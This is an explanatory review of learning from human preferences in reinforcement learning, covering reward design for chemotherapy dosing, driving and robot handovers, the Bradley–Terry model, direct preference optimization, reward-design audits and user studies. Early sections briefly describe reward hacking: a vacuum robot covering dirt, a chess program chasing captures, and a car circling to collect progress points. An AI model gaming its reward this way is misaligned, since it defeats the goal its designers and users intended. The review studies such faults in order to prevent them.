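# Learning from human preferences in medicine, driving and robotics when rewards are hard to write down

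## Rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine to make a series of decisions. People say which of two courses of events is better, and an algorithm works out from many such answers how the machine should act. Researchers developed the method for tasks in which they could not easily put a number on how good each outcome is. Many tasks in medicine, driving and robotics are of this kind.

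When a doctor chooses next month's dose of chemotherapy, a high dose will shrink the tumour but poison the patient, while a low dose may let the tumour grow. To learn dosing by trial and error, a program needs a single scale that combines tumour size, toxicity and the risk of death. Any such scale has to assign a number to a patient's death. The designers of one simulated trial chose −60, which Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues called "a rather arbitrary number" in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011).

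A car that comes up behind a cyclist can squeeze past now, or wait ten seconds and pass with a wide gap. Time and room both matter, but their relative importance changes with the situation. Half a metre of extra room matters a great deal beside a wobbling child and much less beside a rider who is already far over to the side. A reward formula would have to cover all such cases in advance.

A robot handing over a cup has a different difficulty, because the arm's sensors don't measure some of what matters, such as how menacing its motion feels to the other person. The gripper also has to leave enough of the cup free for a hand to take it, and the arm should move without jerks. *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (2025) treats both problems. *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes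 a robot that handed mugs to twelve people making coffee. It cites evidence that the comfortable distance between the arm and the person varies with how menacing and how smooth the motion feels.

### States, actions, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, a machine acts, receives a number for the result and adjusts what it does. The *state* is the description of the situation that the machine uses to choose its action, such as the current tumour size and toxicity. The *action* is what it chooses, here the month's dose. A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions, such as the patient's states and doses over six months of treatment. For the car, a trajectory might be five seconds of driving.

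A *reward function* gives a number to each state and action. The *return* of a trajectory τ is the sum of the rewards along it:

R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ)

where s stands for a state and a for an action. Many versions shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that a good result next month counts for less than the same result today. The machine searches for the policy with the highest expected return, and it has no other information about the goal.

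In their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto call the assumption behind this set-up the reward hypothesis. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes it, roughly, as the idea that we can express whatever we mean by a goal as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. They add that the idea has proved flexible in practice. The reward is always one number, even when the state is a long list of sensor readings and the action is a list of motor voltages.

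### Three ways to tell a machine what is wanted

The direct approach is to write the reward function. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot arm gets +1 for each object it picks up and places, minus a small amount at every step for jerky motion. The designer still has to decide how large that penalty should be. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists unknown trade-offs of this sort among four reasons why rewards are hard to write. Another is reward hacking: a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt may learn to cover the dirt up. A third is that designers often add rewards to guide the learner along the way, and it may pursue those instead of the goal, as when a chess program rewarded for captures takes pieces and loses the game. The fourth is that some events should never happen, but an infinitely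 negative reward breaks the usual algorithms, so the designer has to pick a finite figure, which is how the −60 came about.

Demonstrations avoid the need to specify a numerical reward. A person carries out the task, and the machine either copies the person's actions or infers a reward function that would explain them, a technique known as inverse reinforcement learning. This requires someone who can do the task well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists further problems: demonstrations generally do not determine a single reward function, the learner struggles to outperform its teacher, and people often do not behave as they would want a machine to behave. Demonstration is even harder when the robots' bodies are unfamiliar to people. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was written with swarms of small robots in mind.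 An expert can hardly write a reward for a swarm or show each robot what to do, but can often still rank the behaviours that the robots produce.

Learning from comparisons requires only that a person recognise the better of two trajectories. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag describe this as the least demanding of the three options, since it takes only a few bits of information from the expert. But a plain choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit, whereas a demonstration contains a recommended action for every moment, so a machine that learns from comparisons needs many of them or has to choose its questions well.

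### From comparisons to a policy

The usual method, as Kaufmann and colleagues lay it out, is a loop:

1. The current policy produces trajectories, and a person compares pairs of them.
2. An algorithm fits a reward function whose returns agree with the person's answers as far as possible.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy against the fitted reward, and the improved policy produces new trajectories to compare.

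Fitting a reward requires some assumption about how people answer. The prevalent one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under this model, the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

where exp(x) means 2.718… raised to the power x. Equal returns give a probability of one half. As A's advantage grows, the probability climbs along an S-shaped curve towards 1 without reaching it, which leaves room for slips and changes of mind.

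Suppose the car has two ways of passing the cyclist, and that progress and clearance each have a score between 0 and 1. Pass A is quick and tight, with progress 1.0 and clearance 0.2. Pass B is slower and wider, with progress 0.6 and clearance 0.8. Suppose also that the person judging them gives progress a weight of 2 and clearance a weight of 3. Then

R(A) = 2 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.6

R(B) = 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6

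P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(3.6 − 2.6)) = 1 / (1 + 2.718) ≈ 0.27

The person picks the tight pass about 27% of the time and the wide one about 73% of the time.

A learner has the person's answers but not the weights, so it looks for weights that make those answers as probable as possible. If the person chose B, weights of 2 and 3 give that answer a probability of 0.73. Weights of 2 and 1 would make the returns 2.2 and 2.0 and lower B's probability to 0.45, so the answer is evidence for 2 and 3. However, one answer is not enough to identify the weights. Weights of 0 and 10 fit it even better, and they describe a person who does not care whether the car ever gets past. The learner needs other pairs, including some in which a slightly wider gap adds a lot of time. Current systems usually replace the two weights with a neural network but use the same criterion. Even unlimited answers would leave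 the returns partly undetermined, because the formula contains only the difference between two returns.

Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the last step of the loop is difficult because the reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it. They also note that the algorithm fits the reward to predict people's choices between trajectories but then trains the policy to maximize that reward, which can lead to a poor policy. Maximizing the reward may take the policy into situations unlike any that people compared, where the fitted reward is unreliable.

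### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward function. They were working on language models, where the standard procedure already penalized the new policy for departing from a reference policy, normally the model before training on comparisons. A number β sets the strength of the penalty.

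With the penalty, the best policy's probability for each output is the reference policy's probability multiplied by exp(R/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the two passes, if the reference policy picks A and B equally often and β is 1, the best policy picks A 27% of the time and B 73%. If β is 0.5, the reference policy has less influence and B's share rises to 88%.

Rafailov and colleagues ran this relation in reverse. Anyone who knows the trained policy and the reference policy can recover the difference in returns. In the example with β = 1 it is log(0.73/0.50) − log(0.27/0.50), which comes to 1.0 up to rounding, the same gap as between 3.6 and 2.6. The rescaling factor is hard to compute in real problems, but it is identical for both options and cancels. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a quantity to minimize for each comparison in which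 a person preferred W (the winner) to L (the loser):

loss = −log σ( β log(π(W)/π₀(W)) − β log(π(L)/π₀(L)) )

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the reference policy, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the S-shaped curve from before. Training gradually reduces the average loss over all recorded comparisons, which makes winners more probable and losers less so. The adjustment is strongest for pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could badly damage the language model. In their experiments on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method did at least as well as the longer procedure.

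Roboticists have since applied the formula to trajectories, where it fits less well. The derivation is exact only if chance in the outside world plays no part. That holds for a language model, which alone determines its text, but not for a car, whose policy does not determine whether a cyclist swerves. A preference between whole trajectories also doesn't show which moment led to it. *STARE-VLA* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of training on whole trajectories and responds by dividing each task into stages. *RoDiF* (2026) takes a bolder shortcut by assuming that each action in the preferred trajectory is probably better than its counterpart in the other. That seems doubtful when one bad half-second while overtaking decided the preference.

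A driving system can use direct preference optimization even if no person has compared two drives, because the formula works the same way wherever the comparison comes from. In the iterative version described in *DriveDPO* (2025), a reward model scores a set of candidate trajectories, and the highest-scoring one becomes W and the lowest-scoring one becomes L.

### How the field began

Two groups arrived at the idea independently and presented it at the same European machine learning conference, in Athens in September 2011. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, working near Paris, wanted to train robot swarms without a simulator, because simulating a swarm takes a lot of computation and manufacturing leaves differences between individual robots. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, the robot demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and an algorithm used the rankings to estimate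 how good any policy was. The robot then used the estimate to train itself and pick the next policy to show. In a maze task, the robot reached the target zone after showing the expert 39 policies on average, compared with 140 for a search that used the expert's rankings without learning from them.

Cheng, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and Park, at Marburg and Darmstadt, modified an existing algorithm that simulated every action in a state and learned from that state only if one action was clearly the best. Their version learned from any pair of actions in which one was clearly better, even if both were mediocre. They tested it on balancing a pendulum and on driving an underpowered car out of a valley. As they raised the number of available actions from 3 to 17, the older algorithm's best success rate fell, while the new one's stayed about the same.

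They also allowed a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared. If one treatment ends with a smaller tumour and another with less toxicity, the algorithm may leave them unranked. The Bradley–Terry model can't do this, because every trajectory has a return and any two returns can be ordered.

Neither group asked people to make the comparisons. In the maze, the "expert" was a fixed rule that preferred whichever policy came closer to the target or got there sooner. Cheng and colleagues computed preferences from simulated runs. Researchers argued that comparisons suit human judges before most of the testing on people was done.

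Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this approach up to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which links these papers to today's chatbots. They still called the approach preference-based. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later, in work on language models from 2021 and 2022, and at first meant the same thing. Many researchers now use it more broadly, to include corrections, numerical ratings and comments in ordinary language, and use "preference-based" only for judgements of better and worse.

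### Comparing actions, trajectories or policies

The experts in the two founding papers answered different kinds of questions, and the difference matters in practice. Cheng and colleagues asked them to compare *actions*, such as whether a high dose is better than a medium one in the patient's present state. An algorithm can easily use the answers, since it can pick the preferred action in each state, but the questions are hard for a person. Wirth and colleagues explain that a useful answer has to account for the long-run consequences of each action, so the expert must foresee how the rest of the treatment will go. An answer based only on the next few days may favor the wrong action.

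Comparing *trajectories* shifts work from the person to the algorithm. The person sees both six-month courses, or both passes of the cyclist, and judges what happened. The algorithm must then work out which of the many states and actions in the trajectory were responsible. Wirth and colleagues consider trajectory comparisons the least demanding for the expert and found them the most widely used. These comparisons can mislead if the two trajectories begin differently, because a viewer who prefers the pass on the empty road to the pass in heavy traffic may be judging the traffic rather than the driving.

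Comparing *policies* means judging which rule is better across all the situations it may meet. Akrour and colleagues asked for rankings of policies, but their expert ranked only one demonstration of each, and a poor policy can have a lucky run. A more careful approach treats one policy as better if its trajectories tend to be preferred to the other's over many pairs. This requires many comparisons, and Wirth and colleagues note that they cannot be reused, because each new pair of policies needs its own.

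### What each kind of study can answer

Researchers can study whether people find rewards hard to write by auditing engineers' published reward functions for mistakes, or by running user studies in which volunteers try to write a reward or demonstrate a task. Mathematical theory instead addresses how much a set of comparisons could reveal in principle, and its results hold only as far as its assumptions about how people answer are correct.

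Most tests of algorithms are run in simulation with a *simulated labeller*, a program that answers comparisons by a fixed rule. The researchers know the true reward because they wrote it, so they can measure exactly how close the learned policy comes to the best one, but they can't learn how people would answer. Results with people may be very different. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2022) describes a benchmark in which two leading methods performed well with a faultless labeller and much worse once the labeller made errors.

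Researchers can use hospital records to see where a learned policy would have departed from doctors' decisions and to estimate what would have followed, but the records contain outcomes only for the treatments patients actually received. Laboratory experiments with volunteers can measure how consistently people answer and how many questions a machine needs to ask. When the machine is an exoskeleton or a nerve stimulator, the person comparing the settings also feels them, so a trial can check whether the chosen setting suits that person and whether physical measurements agree. For driving, researchers can ask people to rate recordings and test whether a computed score ranks the same clips as people do, but to learn whether a car trained on such judgements drives better, they have to put the trained policy in control of a car.

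## Can people write rewards or demonstrate what they want? Audits and user studies

### Published rewards for driving

The case for comparisons depends on the claim that people are bad at writing rewards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tested this claim on published work in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from respected driving venues. They arbitrarily chose ten and reconstructed each reward function in full. For nine of the ten, they had to ask the authors for details missing from the paper.

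They then ran eight checks. A reward that fails any of these four has a fault:

- It rewards a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of results.
- It gives the higher return to a trajectory that everyone agrees is worse.
- It makes driving worthwhile at a crash rate that people would not accept.
- It has a loophole, as when a car can collect points for progress by going round in circles.

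The other four are warning signs: an outcome missing from the formula, an outcome counted twice, weights tuned by trial and error, and a paper that describes the problem incompletely.

Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded ways of driving, such as overtaking, steering straight or staying in lane. These are often good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. One team noticed the effect in its own racing car, which kept to the centre of the track and so missed the fastest line.

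For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They presumed that anyone with a stake in the matter would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and in seven of those the crash had the higher return. In one of the seven, written for a roundabout, the car gains up to 5 points for speed every tenth of a second and loses 10 for a collision, so as little as a fifth of a second of driving offsets a crash. The drive that ends in a crash returns 601.5, and staying parked returns −50.

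### How much risk makes driving worthwhile

The other two rewards rank the parked car above the crash, but they could still favour a car that crashes far too often. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return.

In their worked example, a crash returns −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip 10. If a trip succeeds with probability p, the two options are equal when

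10p − 10(1 − p) = −5

which gives p = 0.25. At any higher success rate, driving has the better expected return, even if most trips end in a crash. To turn this into a distance, note that at p = 0.25 there is one successful trip for every three crashes, or a third of a trip per crash. The car also covers half a trip before each crash. If a trip is 1 km long, that makes 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83 km per collision.

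One of the two real rewards was for crossing a junction. Knox and colleagues put its returns at −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting and 0.8 for success. Driving and waiting therefore have the same expected return when the probability of success, p, is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83. Driving has the higher expected return unless the car crashes on more than about one crossing in six, or once every 0.11 km. For the other reward, which was for driving among pedestrians, the threshold was one collision every 1.02 km. Even under this stricter reward, driving would score better than waiting with a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated that drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds do.

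The comparison is rough because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police, the driving tasks were short and simulated, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. But no plausible correction for these differences would close a 2,000-fold gap.

The designers might answer that a heavy crash penalty teaches a car that is just starting to learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Still, the designers chose their rewards to get a simulated car to learn. The audit shows that those rewards fail to express what people want, but it can't show whether the same researchers would have failed if they had tried to express it.

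Knox and colleagues tried to write a driving reward themselves and soon ran into trouble. An obvious measure of progress, the fraction of the route completed, gives the same score to a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. They would much rather use the second. They were more hopeful about expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation already values a statistical life for its own decisions, at $11.6 million in 2020, so even the penalty for a death need not be as arbitrary as the −60 in the simulated cancer trial. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving researchers were still paying too little attention to reward design.

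### Experts writing rewards by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues that they had designed their rewards by choosing weights, training a car, looking at the result and adjusting the weights until they were satisfied. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people go through this process. The participants came from four American research universities and had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research; 17 were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour, and the ten with the best results received a bonus.

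The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature was hungry unless it had just eaten, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. At each step it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The aim was to keep it fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

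A reward of 1 point whenever the creature is fed and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added rewards for intermediate steps, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy did not do the task. Most of the faulty rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones.

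One participant gave the highest reward, 1, for being fed and not thirsty, and the lowest, −1, for being hungry and thirsty. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being fed but thirsty got −0.35. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, even though the ranking of situations looks sensible. A creature that stays at the water collects 0.3 repeatedly, while one that leaves for the food may get thirsty on the way and lose a point at every step back. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants scored situations by how good they seemed in themselves, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The researchers considered this way of scoring the main cause of the faulty rewards.

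If the participants had compared whole trajectories, the algorithm would have done that addition for them. Booth and colleagues did not test this, so their study can't show that the participants would have done better that way.

They also looked for overfitting, where a reward suits one algorithm or group of settings but does badly with others. When they trained learners on 5,196 rewards for this task and then changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, the two rankings of the rewards were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One had discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm in favour of one that scored 1,031. The criterion was generous because it counted a participant as overfitting if any discarded reward clearly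 beat the final one with any of three standard algorithms, even one the participant had not used.

### Demonstrating a driving style

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used a driving simulator to test whether people want an autonomous car to drive as they do. Participants preferred a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did. They liked the style they believed was their own, but they actually drove more aggressively, so a car that faithfully copied them would have been too aggressive for them.

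These drivers could recognise the driving they wanted but did not drive that way themselves, which directly supports one part of the case for comparisons. The style they preferred also varied with the traffic situation, so making a copied policy uniformly gentler would not be enough. A Florida Atlantic University survey of 352 people, reported by Inside Autonomous Vehicles in *what driving behavior passengers want from self driving cars*, also suggested that self-driving cars should behave like less aggressive human drivers. However, the survey relied on people's descriptions of their own driving, which Basu and colleagues had found unreliable.

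The same doubt applies when an algorithm uses clinicians' past treatment as a demonstration. Robot arms add a physical obstacle. Six numbers specify a gripper's position and angle, so an arm with seven joints can hold a cup in the same place in infinitely many postures. A person guiding the arm has to choose one at every moment, even if only the cup matters. Some researchers therefore start with an imperfect demonstration and refine it with comparisons.

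### Dermatologists' reward tables

The strongest evidence that experts can write useful rewards comes from medicine. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) started with an image classifier trained on 10,015 photographs of skin lesions to choose among seven diagnoses. On 1,511 new images, it recognised 61.4% of melanomas, the deadliest of the conditions. Three dermatologists agreed on a table with a reward or penalty for every combination of true and predicted diagnosis, in which mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole carried a larger penalty than the reverse. A second model took the classifier's output and was trained by reinforcement learning to maximise these rewards. It recognised 79.5% of melanomas, and average accuracy across the seven diagnoses rose from 77.8% to 79.2%.

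Barata and colleagues then tested both models as aids to 89 dermatologists, who diagnosed images alone and then with one of the models.

| | No AI | Ordinary classifier | Model trained on the reward table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas recognised | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best choice of treatment | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |

The gains may not have required reinforcement learning. Ten experts also supplied thresholds, such as the probability of cancer above which they would cut a lesion out, and Barata and colleagues applied these to the ordinary classifier without retraining it. When the only options were to remove a lesion or leave it, the two approaches performed about equally. Using thresholds led to the removal of 88.9% of malignant lesions and using rewards led to the removal of 88.0%, compared with 78.2% for the unadjusted classifier. When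 local treatment was also an option, thresholds did better, with 5.2% of malignant lesions mismanaged, compared with 13.4% for rewards.

Rewards did better in a third test, on patients with many moles, where the model considered all of a patient's lesions together. It would have removed 34 of 55 early melanomas and kept 11 more under observation, while the typical expert threshold would have removed 14. But it would also have kept 3,045 harmless lesions, about two in five, under observation.

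Thresholds are numbers too, so either result counts against the idea that experts can't put their priorities into figures. But the task was easy. Each entry in the diagnosis table concerned one judgement about one lesion, so the experts didn't have to consider how rewards add up over time, which Booth and colleagues' participants got wrong. The exact values didn't need to be right either, since changes to the table either made little difference or made the results worse. A doctor planning six months of chemotherapy has neither advantage. The tables also contained only doctors' priorities, and Barata and colleagues suggest that patients should help write them.

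### Using comparisons to correct a written reward

Comparisons can also help people who write rewards by hand. Knox and colleagues' test of the crash against the parked car used a single comparison to find a fault. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, developed the idea into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares a number of pairs of trajectories, the written reward puts the same pairs in order by their returns, and the coefficient measures how well the two agree:

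TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the returns and in the person's judgement, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X counts pairs tied only in the returns, and Y counts pairs tied only in the person's judgement. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the true reward, and multiplying every reward by two doesn't change it.

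In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, a successful trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is better than staying parked. Suppose a cautious person would rather stay parked than take that risk, but otherwise ranks the options in the same order as the reward. The four options (a successful trip, the risky trip, staying parked and a crash) form six pairs, five in the same order and one reversed, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The designer can see from the reversed pair that the crash penalty needs fixing.

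The 2025 study gave 11 practitioners pairs of ready-made rewards for the hungry-and-thirsty task and had them choose the better one. Seeing the coefficient raised their success rate by 41%. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 practitioners the more realistic task of tuning the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a small craft must land on a pad. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of these judgements. All the participants could check the returns that their weights gave to each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

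Learners trained on the rewards from those six reached the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five, and the six found the work less demanding. Of the five rewards written without the coefficient, four never got the craft onto the pad and one succeeded 99% of the time. The coefficient did not reliably predict success, since one reward with a coefficient of 0.62 succeeded every time while another with 0.68 never did. Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights 44 times on average.

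Muslimani and colleagues therefore had an algorithm choose the weights by maximizing a smooth version of the coefficient. The usual Bradley–Terry fit adjusts the weights strongly whenever the reward badly contradicts a person's answer. With the smooth coefficient, that adjustment shrinks, so a few mistaken answers do less damage. From the 148 comparisons, this method produced rewards that led to landing on the pad 70% of the time, against 50% for the usual fit, though a difference of that size could easily be chance. The game's own hand-written reward led to a successful landing every time. In a simulated hopping robot, rewards learned from people's ratings also led to less than half the score that the built-in reward achieved, although the score was measured with the built-in reward.

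One test of the method used Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. Experts watched videos of 79 races and ranked those with the same car from most aggressive to most timid, without seeing any statistics. The algorithm used the 118 comparisons from these rankings to set two weights, one for overtaking and one for collisions, and left the rest of the hand-written reward unchanged. The standard overtaking weight and collision penalty were both 0.5. For an aggressive style, the algorithm raised the overtaking weight to 2.7 and cut the collision penalty almost to zero. For a timid style, it set the overtaking weight to zero and raised the collision penalty to 2.4.

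The resulting drivers differed as intended. The aggressive ones attempted more overtaking, hit more cars, left the track more often and finished higher than the timid ones, but they did not finish significantly higher than drivers trained on the standard reward. Muslimani and colleagues also picked the policies from each training run that best showed the intended style, which will have made the difference between styles larger. Another experiment produced faster laps than the standard reward, at 271 seconds against 276, but in that experiment a program made the comparisons from lap times.

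In this experiment, people listed the factors that mattered, and comparisons determined how much weight each one got. This approach suits rewards whose factors are known, but it would not help if an important one, such as a passenger's fear, were missing from the list.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as computer code. Earlier systems often relied on an existing score to tell them which reward had worked, which brings back the original problem. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried to manage without one. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a description of the game's data and a single instruction, to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The procedure had four rounds:

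1. GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, and a filter based on the alignment coefficient kept five.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trained a driver on each of the five.
3. A second model, GPT-4.1, compared the drivers in pairs from video and race data, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the answers into a ranking.
4. A person wrote comments on the best driver, which went into the instructions for the next round.

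The benchmark was GT Sophy, a driver that beats top human players and whose reward experts had refined over a long period. Ma and colleagues ran the procedure ten times and used GT Sophy's training runs to set limits on collisions and time off the track. All ten final drivers stayed within these limits, and three had better average finishing places than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of ten stayed within the limits and one did better than GT Sophy.

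The comparisons in the third step were nearly as good as people's. Ten people familiar with the game agreed with one another on 79% of pairs, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them on 74%. The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 comparisons to predict which rewards would work, and each run collected at most 40.

Ma and colleagues also examined how the generated rewards differed. After they retuned the weights, the rewards were nearly identical to the best one, so GPT-4o had chosen much the same terms each time and varied mainly in how it weighted them. Newer models may well choose better weights, and results from one car on one track don't establish a limit on what those models can do. The drop in performance without a person's comments is harder to attribute to coding skill, because one sentence about sportsmanship doesn't specify how much contact is too much, and someone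 has to decide that.

### Impossible to write, or easy to get wrong

These studies show that people often fail to find a good reward even when it is simple, usually because they misjudge how rewards add up or how much weight each part should have. None of the studies found a task for which a good reward is impossible. A reward made of four numbers works for the hungry-and-thirsty task, the standard Lunar Lander reward works every time, and experts produced both GT Sophy's reward and the skin-cancer tables.

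The user studies could hardly have found anything stronger, because the researchers could only judge a participant's reward right or wrong on tasks with a score for success. They chose tasks with scores such as the number of steps spent fed or the number of landings on the pad. Nobody has an agreed score for six months of chemotherapy or for passing a cyclist. Knox and colleagues could fault seven driving rewards without such a score because they needed only one comparison, between a crash and a parked car, and could expect everyone to agree on it.

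## What comparisons can reveal about a reward

People can rank a parked car above a crash without assigning numbers to either. But a ranking may not be enough for a machine that chooses a dose or a gap for overtaking, because it has to weigh outcomes that are uncertain. Theorists have worked out what a learner could infer about the reward from unlimited comparisons, and what the designer has to assume to fill in the rest.

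### Ranking policies without numbers

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, gave the early work on partial orders a mathematical framework. Preferences between trajectories were hard to extend to policies, because a policy can produce many trajectories with different probabilities, and without numerical rewards there is no expected return to compare. They used stochastic dominance instead. One policy dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely as the other to produce that outcome or a better one.

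Suppose a treatment can end in four ways. The best is a small tumour with mild toxicity, and the worst is death. A small tumour with severe toxicity and a large tumour with mild toxicity fall in between, and the doctors do not rank these two against each other. The table gives the probability of each outcome under three policies and, in brackets, the probability of that outcome or a better one.

| Outcome | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
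|---|---|---|---|
| Small tumour, mild toxicity | 50% (50%) | 10% (10%) | 40% (40%) |
| Small tumour, severe toxicity | 20% (70%) | 10% (20%) | 45% (85%) |
| Large tumour, mild toxicity | 20% (70%) | 40% (50%) | 10% (50%) |
| Death | 10% (100%) | 40% (100%) | 5% (100%) |

Policy 1 dominates policy 2 because three of its bracketed figures are higher than policy 2's and none is lower. Dominance does not rank policies 1 and 3, because policy 1 gives the best outcome more often, while policy 3 more often leaves a small tumour and causes half as many deaths.

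Fürnkranz and colleagues propose checking one outcome at a time as a reasonable choice, but this test can also favor a policy that kills half the patients over one that keeps everyone alive. Suppose the deadly policy produces the best outcome for the other half, while the safe policy always leads to one of the two middle outcomes, each half the time. The deadly policy dominates because it has a 50% chance of the best outcome, against 0% for the safe policy, and the two tie at 50% for each middle outcome or better. A stricter test would also compare groups of outcomes, such as all those that the patient survives. It would leave this pair unranked, so it is safer but produces even fewer rankings.

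When many pairs are left uncompared, there may be no single best policy, only a set of policies that no other policy dominates, and someone still has to choose among them. In the cancer simulation that Fürnkranz and colleagues ran, even random dosing belonged to this set when they judged policies by average outcomes. Partial orders also lack an equivalent of the Bellman equation, which ordinary algorithms use to pass information about later states back to earlier decisions. Fürnkranz and colleagues left open the question of when preferences about single actions are enough to reconstruct the best policy.

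### Inferring the size of a preference from disagreement

The Bradley–Terry model gives each preference a size as well as a direction. If a share p of answers favour A over B, the formula can be rearranged to give the difference in return:

R(A) − R(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes are useful because their frequency indicates how far apart two returns are. A 73% majority implies a difference of 1, a 90% majority 2.2 and a 99% majority 4.6. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that unlimited comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors reveal this difference, whereas comparisons without errors reveal only the order of the returns. They add that the result relies heavily on people making errors in exactly the pattern the model assumes.

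How often people agree can be a poor guide to how much something matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of two improvements to a language model's answers, one that corrects an obvious spelling mistake and one that removes dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved answer in both cases, so a model that infers importance from agreement would treat the two as equally important. Most datasets also include each pair only once, so they can't show how often people agree.

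Whitfill and Slocum proved that no algorithm using only choices between answers can always find the language model a developer would like best, because the choices don't show how to weigh an improvement on one question against a loss on another. They then asked people how much they would pay for the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs. The amounts did not follow the distribution that the Bradley–Terry model implies. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This test favours the model trained on amounts, and nobody actually had to pay, but the choices clearly had not conveyed the same information. Wirth and colleagues had noticed a related problem in reinforcement learning, where existing algorithms gave every comparison equal weight, although those that could prevent a major accident might deserve more.

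A 73% majority can also arise in two ways. Each person may waver and choose A 73% of the time, or 73 out of 100 people may firmly want A while the other 27 firmly want B. The Bradley–Terry model fits the same reward difference of 1 in both cases, even though the first group could share one treatment and the second needs two. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the different types of people who gave the answers, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary. Pooling the answers still settles the disagreement, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that Bradley–Terry fitting can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing one person's interests against another's. Direct preference optimization has the same problem.

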